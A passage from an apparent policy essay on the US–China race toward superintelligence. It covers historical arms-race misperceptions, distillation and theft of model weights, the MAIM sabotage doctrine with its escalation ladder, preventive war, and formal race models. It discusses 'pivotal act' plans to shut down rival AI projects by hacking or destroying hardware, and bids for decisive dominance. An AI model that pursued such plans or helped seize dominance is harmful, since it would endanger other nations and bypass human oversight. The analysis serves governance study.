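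The project continued after some of its members learned this. Late in 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat heard from a British colleague that there was no German programme to deter. He was the only scientist to resign, and the authorities threatened to deport him if he revealed why. One commenter on Belfield's essay says the other scientists at Los Alamos had access to the same information.

Daniel Ellsberg joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred such missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg doubted he would live to collect a pension, so he didn't join RAND's generous scheme. In 1961, a new intelligence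 estimate found that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles. America had about forty. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages".

Belfield thinks these mistakes brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade and the build-up of intercontinental missiles by about five years. These are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, but it is fairly clear how a mistaken belief can start a real race. America hurried to stay ahead of Germany, but Soviet spies stole so much from the Manhattan Project that the Soviet Union got its own bomb only four years after the war.

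Secrecy prolonged the false belief in a missile gap. The Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but officials sidelined their objections. When the 1961 estimate proved them right, the government classified it above Top Secret, and the build-up continued. Even correcting the error caused alarm. In October 1961 an American official, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech influenced by Ellsberg, signalling that the US government knew there was no gap. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and the speech looked like a deliberate humiliation in reply. The Soviets soon carried out the largest nuclear test in history. Belfield suggests that the episode may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later.

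The Soviet Union made the same kind of mistake about biological weapons. President Nixon ended America's programme in 1969, and both countries signed a ban in 1972. Nixon's restraint was genuine, but Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat, and at least partly for that reason they built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The stories of Szilárd and Ellsberg show that people sometimes exaggerate their rivals' progress, but they don't prove that people usually do. General Groves and others made the opposite error when they expected the Soviet bomb much later than it came. After a commenter objected that Belfield had picked two cases that fit his essay's argument, Belfield agreed that he was telling a cautionary tale and had not tried to establish which error is more common.

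Another commenter saw hindsight bias, arguing that nobody in America in 1942 could rule out a Nazi bomb, which would have been a catastrophe, so it was sensible to build one first. Belfield accepts this argument, but says better intelligence would have been very valuable and objects that it changed so little when it came.

China also differs from wartime Germany in ways that weaken the analogy. Germany had no serious bomb project, while China has several companies whose models are close to the frontier, and anyone can test the ones they release. It is less clear what the Chinese government wants these models for, or whether it has a secret project of its own.

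AI is also profitable. The Manhattan Project needed a wartime government to pay for it, but companies would build advanced AI even if nobody feared China. In 2022 Belfield imagined an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, costing about $84 billion a year. By Sytsma's figures, the world spent more than that on cloud infrastructure in a single quarter of 2025, although much of it was for ordinary computing. An American sprint could therefore start without a mistaken belief in a Chinese one. But such a belief could still turn a commercial contest into a secret military one, which would be much harder to stop.

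### What the intention alone might do

Rivals might also react badly to a plan that no government has adopted. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch warned against even intending to shut down competitors, whether by hacking them, destroying their hardware, turning the public against them or threatening them. He predicted that such an intention would strain relations with outsiders, create distrust within the team, add pressure to act rashly, speed up the race and frighten other developers. He thought that the leading laboratories did not hold such intentions, so nobody has tested these predictions on the kind of organisation he had in mind. The best evidence comes from organisations that resemble it in some ways.

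Critch expected other institutions to avoid working with a team that treated them as enemies. In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. He wanted democracies to slow only as far as they could without losing their lead over China, according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, two of his main competitors, said they agreed. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports. Amodei's proposal was far milder than a pivotal act, yet China still reacted badly to it. However, he also asked for tighter controls on chip exports, which Beijing would have resented whatever his reasons.

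**Distrust within the team.** RAND in the 1950s is evidence against Critch's prediction. Ellsberg recalled a sense of brotherhood and very frank debate. When he ventured an opinion in his first meeting, the strategist Herman Kahn told him he was "absolutely wrong", and Ellsberg felt he had found a home. But he and his colleagues were debating how to close the missile gap, and had little reason to ask whether it existed. The Manhattan Project fits the prediction better. Groves kept many scientists out of decisions about how to use the bomb, and the threat against Rotblat suggests that his superiors feared others would follow him.

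**Rash action.** In July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, Szilárd and other scientists petitioned Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender. The Secretary of State kept the petition from reaching Truman, and America bombed two cities in August. This looks like the pressure Critch describes on a team to use a powerful technology once it finally has it. But the war would have created such pressure anyway, and America did not use its monopoly over the next four years to destroy the Soviet programme.

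**A faster race.** Critch thought that developers would compete harder if they expected the winner to take everything, since each would want some control over the future and a chance to apply its own ideas about alignment. Some people in China argue this way. *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026) describes an article by Huang Ping, a public policy scholar in Shenzhen, who fears that China could lose its technological sovereignty. Huang wants strong state backing for open-source AI, "unconventional" ways to train and fund researchers, and a shift of basic research from universities to companies. But he is one academic, and a government might adopt the same reforms just to make its industry competitive.

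**Fear among other developers.** Critch expected competitors to learn of the plan from staff who changed jobs. They might then fear for their own safety, because a raid on their hardware could injure people. He gives no example of this happening. Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* after leaving OpenAI, but it presented his own ideas rather than a secret company plan. Rivals no longer need informants, because the best-known plans of this kind are in published essays and a report to Congress. Critch also worried about jokes. He had often heard people say that a laboratory should "melt all the chip fabs" once it had AGI. They usually took it back when he pressed them, but an outsider might not know to question them.

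The evidence is best for strained outside relations and a faster race, and in both cases it concerns governments more than companies.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

American alarm depends heavily on what China is trying to do. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, partly because they see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and because Chinese leaders do not talk in public as if they were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in the policies that such a threat would justify. Rendall and colleagues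 add that America has been inconsistent, repeatedly relaxing its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

China's latest five-year plan mostly supports their judgement. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", even though Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 best language models on one index in March 2026. *China's next five-year bet*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, contrasts the Chinese focus on spreading AI through particular industries with the billions Americans are spending on superintelligence.

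The plan says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium reads "explore" as a sign that Beijing is not yet sure how to reach AGI and may not want to base its strategy on a disputed idea. One commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* points out that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, has appeared in AI plans since 2017 and may mean only general-purpose AI, which need not match humans at everything. The reply was that a five-year plan carries more weight than those earlier documents because officials' promotions usually depend on its priorities.

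Other evidence points to Chinese ambition. The same plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to make China self-reliant in technology. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an appeal for Washington to help pace AI development, but *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic* (Hsu) says Chinese authorities have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to Chinese AI. Such restrictions would be one of the signs that Rendall and colleagues say are missing.

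On balance, this evidence suggests that China wants to be a leading AI power and doesn't want to depend on America. It doesn't show a national project to reach superintelligence first. But public plans are poor evidence about secret ones, and Chinese companies could reach superintelligence through ordinary competition even if their government never made it a goal.

Many American officials would rather not wait for proof that China is sprinting to build advanced AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). The best argument for this view is the same as the one for the Manhattan Project. If a hidden Chinese sprint could lead to permanent domination, even a small chance of such a sprint may justify a large effort, and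 by the time the evidence was clear, it might be too late to catch up.

That reasoning would be sound if America's choice had no effect on China's. Suppose there is a 10% chance that China is secretly sprinting, and that if it is, it would certainly win unless America sprinted too. Suppose also that an American sprint would raise the chance of a Chinese one to 60%, and that China would win a quarter of such contests. China would then win 15% of the time instead of 10%, so sprinting would have made the outcome America feared more likely. If an American sprint raised the chance of a Chinese one only to 30%, China would win 7.5% of the time, and sprinting would have helped. In these invented examples, whether sprinting helps depends on how strongly China reacts, which is very hard to know in advance. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the idea that there is a race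 becomes widely accepted.

Governments can also try to find out more before they decide. Belfield suggests watching for top researchers who stop publishing, large new concentrations of computing power and unusual government spending. Spies could help too. These methods would not reliably reveal a breakthrough in algorithms, but they would cost much less than a sprint. Better information in the 1950s would have shown years earlier that the missile gap did not exist.

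### How American talk of winning sounds in China

On 13 September 2026 Trump told reporters in Ireland that he didn't want to lose America's edge over China and that winning would help deal with AI's risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). His slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" expresses the same idea. The *Global Times* responded the next day with Chen's article, which argued that declaring a winner would not remove the shared risks. Xin Qiang, who studies America at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the newspaper that a winner-takes-all approach would make common rules harder to agree on. He also warned against using AI governance to "lock in existing technological advantages".

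Ten days later, in the article that Sputnik reprinted, the trade researcher Li Yong said that American politicians and technology companies see AI as key to whether American hegemony can continue. Another researcher, Zhou Mi, said Americans assume that other countries "will do to them what they would do to others", which is a fair description of how a security dilemma looks to the other side.

*从技术到权力* ("From technology to power"; Cai and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion at greater length, describing a change in the logic of American AI strategy during Trump's second term. In *Chinese and US experts agree* (Chen and Chen), Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, blames Silicon Valley for leading the American government to believe that countries will squash one another as companies do. He thinks this assumption may be wrong.

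The bluntest reply came from Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, who said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reports that he saw open-source AI as one way to prevent such dominance. China's government has been more restrained. Its foreign ministry said it was willing to hold talks with America about AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *特朗普：美中兩國正在人工智能領域爭奪領導地位 在這一領域只會有贏家和輸家* (2026), which also reports Trump's statement at the end of September that AI would have only winners and losers.

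Much of this comes from state media, which choose their experts and have an interest in making America look aggressive. It shows what China wants foreigners to hear, which may differ from what its leaders privately think. The commentators mostly accuse America of protecting its hegemony and its companies. They say little about a superintelligence that could disarm China, so for now they seem to fear containment more than conquest.

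They were just as suspicious of Americans who wanted to slow down. The industry analyst Ma Jihua told the *Global Times* that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". If Chinese officials share that view, gentler language from Washington would probably not reassure them while the chip controls remain.

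## How rivals can answer: theft, sabotage and attack

A government that expects the leading country's AI to dominate it can copy that country's models, steal them, sabotage the project building them, or go to war. Copying and theft are cheap and carry little risk of war, but they work only while the leading country's models are exposed to them. If it blocks both, its rivals may have only sabotage and force left.

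### Copying what the leader sells

The mildest response is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company opens accounts with the leading developer, sends the developer's model millions of questions, and trains its own model on the answers. The company needs access to the stronger model and enough chips and engineers for the training.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that in talks that July, Chinese officials defended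 it as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies could lengthen their lead a good deal by finding and closing the accounts involved, but if distillation is only one factor among several, Chinese companies would stay fairly close behind anyway.

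Distillation is unlikely to start a war. The leader can ban accounts, sue, or ask its government for sanctions and tighter chip controls. It can also stop selling its best model and use it only for its own research, which a serious attempt to build superintelligence first might require anyway. The leader would lose revenue, but its rivals could no longer distill its latest model and would have to steal it instead.

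### Stealing the model itself

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the files has the model without paying to train it. The thief needs an insider or a way into the developer's network, and then enough chips to run the model.

Analysts who otherwise disagree say that AI developers protect their model weights badly. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney (2025) judged that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Replying to that article and others in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax". These are expert judgements rather than the results of attempted break-ins. Wildeford and Delaney add that AI could greatly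 strengthen both attackers and defenders.

Theft defeats the purpose of a lead, which is to give developers time for safety work. Suppose an American project is a year ahead of a Chinese one and plans to use six months of that lead to pause and work on safety. On the day the pause begins, Chinese spies copy its best model. The Chinese project keeps developing that model while the American one pauses, so by the end of the pause the Americans may well be behind. They could avoid this by cancelling the pause, but then their lead would have produced no extra safety. The Chinese project would also have a powerful model whose alignment the Americans had not finished checking.

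Stealing a model doesn't make the two sides equal, because a country with a fifth as many chips can run only about a fifth as many copies. For this reason, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warns that China might not keep up with the United States even if both had the same models.

Even so, theft may make war less likely. A country that can steal each new model has less reason to fear domination, and so less reason to attack. One commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article counts theft as a kind of sabotage, because it also narrows the gap between the leader and its rival. Governments are also used to espionage, and respond to it with expulsions and indictments more often than with military force.

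Better security therefore has drawbacks that its advocates rarely consider. It protects the lead and keeps terrorists and criminals from getting dangerous models, but it also takes away a rival's safest way of keeping up and makes it harder for the rival to judge how worried it should be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a stand-off based on threats of sabotage needs security strong enough to stop thieves who don't work for a state, but weak enough for states to see one another's progress and interfere with it. That balance may be hard to strike, since criminals can buy or copy many of the tools that spies use.

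### Sabotage as a deterrent

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence. If America were about to succeed, China would face either an opponent that might be able to disarm it or, if America lost control of its AI, the same runaway AI as everyone else. China would therefore have a reason to disrupt the project, and America would have the same reason to disrupt a Chinese one. Because each side expects the other to act, neither dares to make a bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

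The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off between the superpowers, but under MAIM rivals strike before the project is finished. In the nuclear stand-off, a country can own thousands of warheads without provoking an attack, and its enemy retaliates only after it fires them.

The strikes would follow an escalation ladder. A state would begin with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. If the project continued, the state could move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The other side would have a chance to back down at each step.

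Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM partly as a description of the situation the great powers are already in. The best evidence for this is that AI projects are vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, and that powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. But the ability to sabotage a project doesn't prove that anyone intends to. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), asks why, if the theory is right, nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but this was part of a wider conflict with the United States and apparently not an attempt to hold back anyone's superintelligence.

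MAIM is also a proposal. Its authors want governments to make the stand-off steadier by meeting certain conditions:

- **Red lines.** States should discuss which projects they would find intolerable. Hendrycks's main example is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research without humans.
- **Exposure.** They should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and should avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals lose hope of stopping them.
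- **Transparency.** They should let rivals see enough to avoid false alarms, at first through spying and later through agreed inspections.

Oscar Delaney, one of MAIM's early critics, later estimated for IAPS how likely the theory is to come true, taking China as the country that feels threatened. He breaks it into three claims, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone builds superintelligence (about 70% likely).
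2. China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. America will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that the whole sequence happens, which is the result Delaney stresses. A more alarming result is the roughly 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and America refuses to back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but anyone who finds them reasonable should expect sabotage to fail as a deterrent in about two of every five cases where China tries it seriously.

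### Whether rivals would see the danger in time

A foreign government has to judge a rival's AI progress from a distance. Wildeford and Delaney argue that progress towards superintelligence is less obvious than a nuclear attack, because a developer can advance in steps so small that none of them justifies an attack. Abecassis adds that developers themselves can't predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software flaws, and that they often make a model much more capable after its initial training.

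The red line around automated research is an example of this problem. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, and there may never be a particular day when this help turns into an intelligence explosion. METR's staff worked inside the company and still reached only an uncertain estimate of the speed-up. Chinese spies would need to be much more certain than that before recommending an attack.

Abecassis also finds part of the plan circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* says the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't detect, and it may need those inspections to detect it.

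Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies can already see a good deal, and that in most forecasts an intelligence explosion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no country has tried to take down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian jets near NATO countries. Nobody knows exactly what would get a pilot shot down, but the uncertainty still makes pilots careful.

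These comparisons help less than they seem to. Taking down a power grid or flying a fighter into foreign airspace is obviously hostile, so people know what to avoid even when the warning is vague. But training better models is the ordinary work of AI companies, so a vague warning against going too far would either cover nearly everything they do or be ignored.

Hendrycks and Khoja's second answer is that early, limited attacks can themselves show where the line is. But they also say that MAIM works even when nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, and the two claims are hard to reconcile. A project whose computers keep failing may give up because success looks unlikely, whoever is to blame, but it can't learn what China objects to unless it knows that China caused the failures.

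### Whether delay would be enough

Sabotage might slow a project without stopping it. Engineers monitor a model's performance throughout training, and if somebody corrupts the model, they can go back to an earlier saved version. It is also hard to disable all of a project's hardware. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, which probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. He has also taken part in tabletop exercises in which people play the American and Chinese governments. The two sides often sabotaged each other, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not yet seen sabotage stop AI development in any of these games, though he admits that the sample is small.

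RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object that the threat of attack may not deter anyone, even if the attack would work. A country that gives in must abandon its programme, and it would lose about as much if it went ahead and was attacked, so it might as well try.

Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a country, and the country would lose 5 if its project were ruined. On average, trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 5/105, or about 4.8%. Saboteurs would therefore have to stop more than 95% of such attempts to make trying not worthwhile. They could instead increase the loss from failure by threatening the country's ports or military bases. If that loss rose to 100, stopping half of the attempts would be enough, but the saboteurs would now be threatening war. Abecassis describes this as a shift from deterrence by denial, which makes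 an attempt likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which makes the country regret trying. Denial is usually more stable, and he doubts that sabotage alone can provide enough of it.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. The threat of sabotage forces a determined racer to spend money on protection instead of research, and may steer it away from the riskiest methods. If the racer ignores every warning, its rivals at least learn what it intends. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can agree on something more reliable.

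A stronger reply is that a country afraid of being dominated only has to keep its rival's lead small, not stop its rival for ever. If American models are three months ahead, sabotage that delays America by three months removes the lead, and sabotage every year might keep it from growing back. This would work best before an intelligence explosion, when a lead of a few months is still a small advantage. Later, the saboteur might have to succeed again every few weeks.

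MAIM could also become less effective over time for another reason. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that sabotaging data centres doesn't stop people from finding better algorithms or designing better chips. As these improvements accumulate, a developer may be able to build a dangerous system without a huge data centre, which would leave rivals without their most visible target.

### How sabotage could become a war

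Every step of escalation risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer risking American domination later to risking nuclear war now. Hendrycks and Khoja's example of the power grid supports the same conclusion. If vague nuclear threats have protected the grid, America could try to protect its data centres in the same way, which would make MAIM a much weaker deterrent.

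In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats the RAND criticisms and argues that the doctrine itself is dangerous. He says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could probably block any later strike, so the rival would feel pressure to act early, on poor evidence. He and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

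The estimate of hundreds of targets may be too high, since only the largest data centres can train the most advanced models. But the worry about acting early doesn't depend on the number. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could cause a war, but say that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers and that MAIM's red lines and inspections would reduce them. They also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is coercive. They see sabotage as self-defence against a coercive bid for total dominance.

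That is a fair answer when a rival really is making such a bid. But a government can rarely be sure of that, and the security dilemma makes honest mistakes likely. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect, and welcome, a change in international norms that would make governments more willing to accept attacks on AI projects. If that change comes before anyone can reliably tell a bid for dominance from ordinary competition, it will be easier to start a war by mistake.

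### When states attack to stop a rival's rise

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), examines when AGI might lead to one and concludes that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* bases the risk of a preventive attack on four conditions, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the published version. They are the shift in power a state expects, how well an attack would work, the losses the state would suffer by attacking, and whether it thinks conflict with its rival is coming anyway. States are most likely to attack when they expect a large shift that would leave them at the mercy of an enemy, and think force would prevent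 it with acceptable losses.

Two nuclear powers competing over AI would seldom meet all four conditions. The size of the shift is in dispute, and if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, the country that is behind has time to catch up. An attack might only delay the project, and it could start a nuclear war, causing the destruction it was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, unlike China and Russia, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

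Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This fits their four conditions. A country that already has AGI knows how powerful it is, may have better weapons because of it, and can see how much it would lose if the monopoly ended. A country that is behind would have to attack a stronger opponent on the basis of a forecast. Plans to build advanced AI first could therefore lead to war even if no rival attacked the leader, because the leader might attack a rival. The main precedent, the American nuclear monopoly, is mildly encouraging, since the United States never used force to keep it.

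The risk of an attack rises if leaders become convinced that superintelligence will arrive quickly and decide which country prevails. In Burdette and Demelash's analysis, the risk is highest when leaders expect explosive growth, a decisive military advantage and a lasting reward for getting there first. Advocates of going first want governments to adopt roughly these beliefs. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who work on AI policy, who can either explain to politicians how powerful the technology may be and make an attack more likely, or keep quiet and hope for the best.

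Some American analysts are already considering strikes. Jacob Stokes, whose *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) examines how AGI could affect US-Chinese competition, said at an online event that American agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures to keep China from reaching AGI first. Those measures might include espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres, according to a *South China Morning Post* report quoted in Quick Luddite Notes' *Look who wants to start another war!* Stokes was discussing a contingency and did not advise a strike now, but Chinese planners who read the report have a new reason to hide their data centres.

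The countries furthest behind may be the most dangerous. Russia has a weak AI industry and, unlike China, can't hope to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a country might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A weak nuclear power could instead make its retaliation more automatic. The Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system, known in the West as the "dead hand", and Rendall and colleagues think something similar might appeal to states that are losing ground. It would deter a disarming strike without requiring an attack on anyone, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war with little or no human decision.

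### Taiwan's chip factories

A rival could also attack the supply of chips. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims and has never ruled out taking by force. A Chinese blockade would need ships and aircraft but no strike on American soil. Export controls already keep many of the best chips from Chinese companies, so a halt in supply would hurt them less than it would hurt the Americans.

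A blockade of Taiwan would work slowly. American companies could go on training models with the chips they already had, but they would struggle to add more for years, because new chip factories take that long to build. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, which would reduce the shortage a little. A blockade would therefore seriously damage a project that was several years from success, but might not stop one that had only months to go. A Chinese government that wanted to use a blockade would have to act early, before it could be sure of the danger.

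It would also risk the war that sabotage was meant to avoid. The United States has never said exactly what it would do if China attacked Taiwan, but its possible responses include military intervention and severe economic penalties. China's claim to the island is much older than the AI industry, so Washington might not know whether a blockade was about chips or sovereignty, or what concession over AI would end it. Conversely, Delaney points out that if fighting over Taiwan had already begun for other reasons, attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish.

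### Hardening the target, or reassuring the rival

A leader that fears attack can make its AI industry harder to destroy. Burdette and Demelash recommend that America spread its computing over many protected data centres, with spares, so that no single strike would achieve much. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, as part of a strategy that tries neither to win the race nor to slow it. Mazarr would add formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI projects. He argues that nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to survive an attack and retaliate, and that MAIM reverses this logic by keeping both sides permanently ready to strike.

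RAND's researchers want data centres protected so that no country is tempted to attack them, but under MAIM, Hendrycks and his colleagues want them to stay exposed so that no country can safely bid for dominance. Which approach is safer depends largely on whether superintelligence would bring dominance. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, with no single moment at which one side could disarm the other. If so, protecting data centres removes the temptation to attack without depriving the rival of anything vital. But if a lead could become decisive, a rival that saw the leader burying its data centres might conclude that it had to attack before the work was finished.

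The leader can also try to reduce its rivals' fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that America could lower the risk of preventive war by showing that it would not trample its adversaries once it had advanced AI. Even a little more confidence in that restraint might keep them from taking so desperate a step. Delaney suggests that America could write into the instructions that govern its AI models that they must never help it overthrow a foreign government, and must block any attempt to build a model without that rule.

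He doubts that Washington would accept such tight limits on itself. Any promise would also have to hold once the leader was strong enough to break it without consequences. A government that wants AI mainly for growth or defence could at least make such a promise honestly, but one that plans to shut down every other AI project could not, because the promise would rule out its plan.

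## How competition lowers safety precautions: the formal models

A developer that has fallen behind can try to catch up by spending less time and money on safety, which is a less drastic response than theft, sabotage or war. The leader, expecting this, may cut its own precautions to stay in front. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have modeled this process mathematically since 2013. Their models leave out most of what happens inside real companies and governments, but researchers can use them to work out which conditions make a race dangerous. A plan to win alone would change several of those conditions.

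### Nash equilibrium

Most of the models are solved by finding a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

Suppose two companies have each built a new AI model and can either test it for six months or release it immediately. If both test, each gets a benefit worth 3. If both release immediately, neither gains ground on the other and both face more danger, so each gets 2. If only one tests, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. Each company does better by releasing immediately, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other tests, and 2 instead of 1 if the other releases immediately. So both release immediately, which is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both would be better off if both tested.

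An equilibrium can therefore be bad for every player, even if none of them is foolish or malicious. This can happen when players choose separately and cannot make a binding agreement that would leave them better off.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, applied this idea to teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model has only a few parts:

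- Each team has a capability, c, which determines how fast it could build the AI with no precautions.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms every team equally.
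- A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity towards each other.

A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Call the gap between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can stand aside and let it win. The leader's AI then works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team on average. The second team can also try to win by being less careful. To make up for the gap, its own safety would have to be just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth just under s − Δ to it. It gains nothing by undercutting the leader when

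s − Δ = s(1 − e), which simplifies to s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. A higher level would let the second team win by taking fewer precautions, and a lower one would add risk for nothing, since the leader would have won anyway.

Suppose the teams' capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, a gap of 0.2. At an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which means a 60% chance. The second team loses in both cases, but competition from it is why the leader takes such risks. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the second team's safety level as (1 − e)Δ/e, where e is enmity and Δ is the capability gap. This is 0 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. At these levels the two teams' scores are equal,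 so the leader would lose if it became even slightly more careful.

To find the average danger, Armstrong and colleagues draw the capabilities at random. If both are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap is 1/3. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals the gap, so average safety is 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 2/3. At an enmity of 0.5, safety is twice the gap until the gap reaches 0.5, and complete beyond that. Small gaps are more common than large ones, with a probability density of 2(1 − Δ). Gaps below 0.5 therefore contribute

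∫ 2Δ × 2(1 − Δ) dΔ, from 0 to 0.5, which is 1/3,

and larger gaps, which occur a quarter of the time, contribute 1/4. Average safety is 7/12, and the risk of disaster is 5/12, or about 42%. For any enmity from 0 to 1, the average risk with two such teams works out at e − e²/3.

### What more enmity and more teams do

Enmity measures how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. Suppose a government thinks it would lose 100 times as much if a disaster killed everyone as it would if its rival won safely. Its enmity is then 0.01. If both sides felt this way, the average risk would be only about 1%. The risk becomes alarming when the players think that losing would be nearly as bad as extinction. People who expect the winner to dominate everyone forever come close to thinking this.

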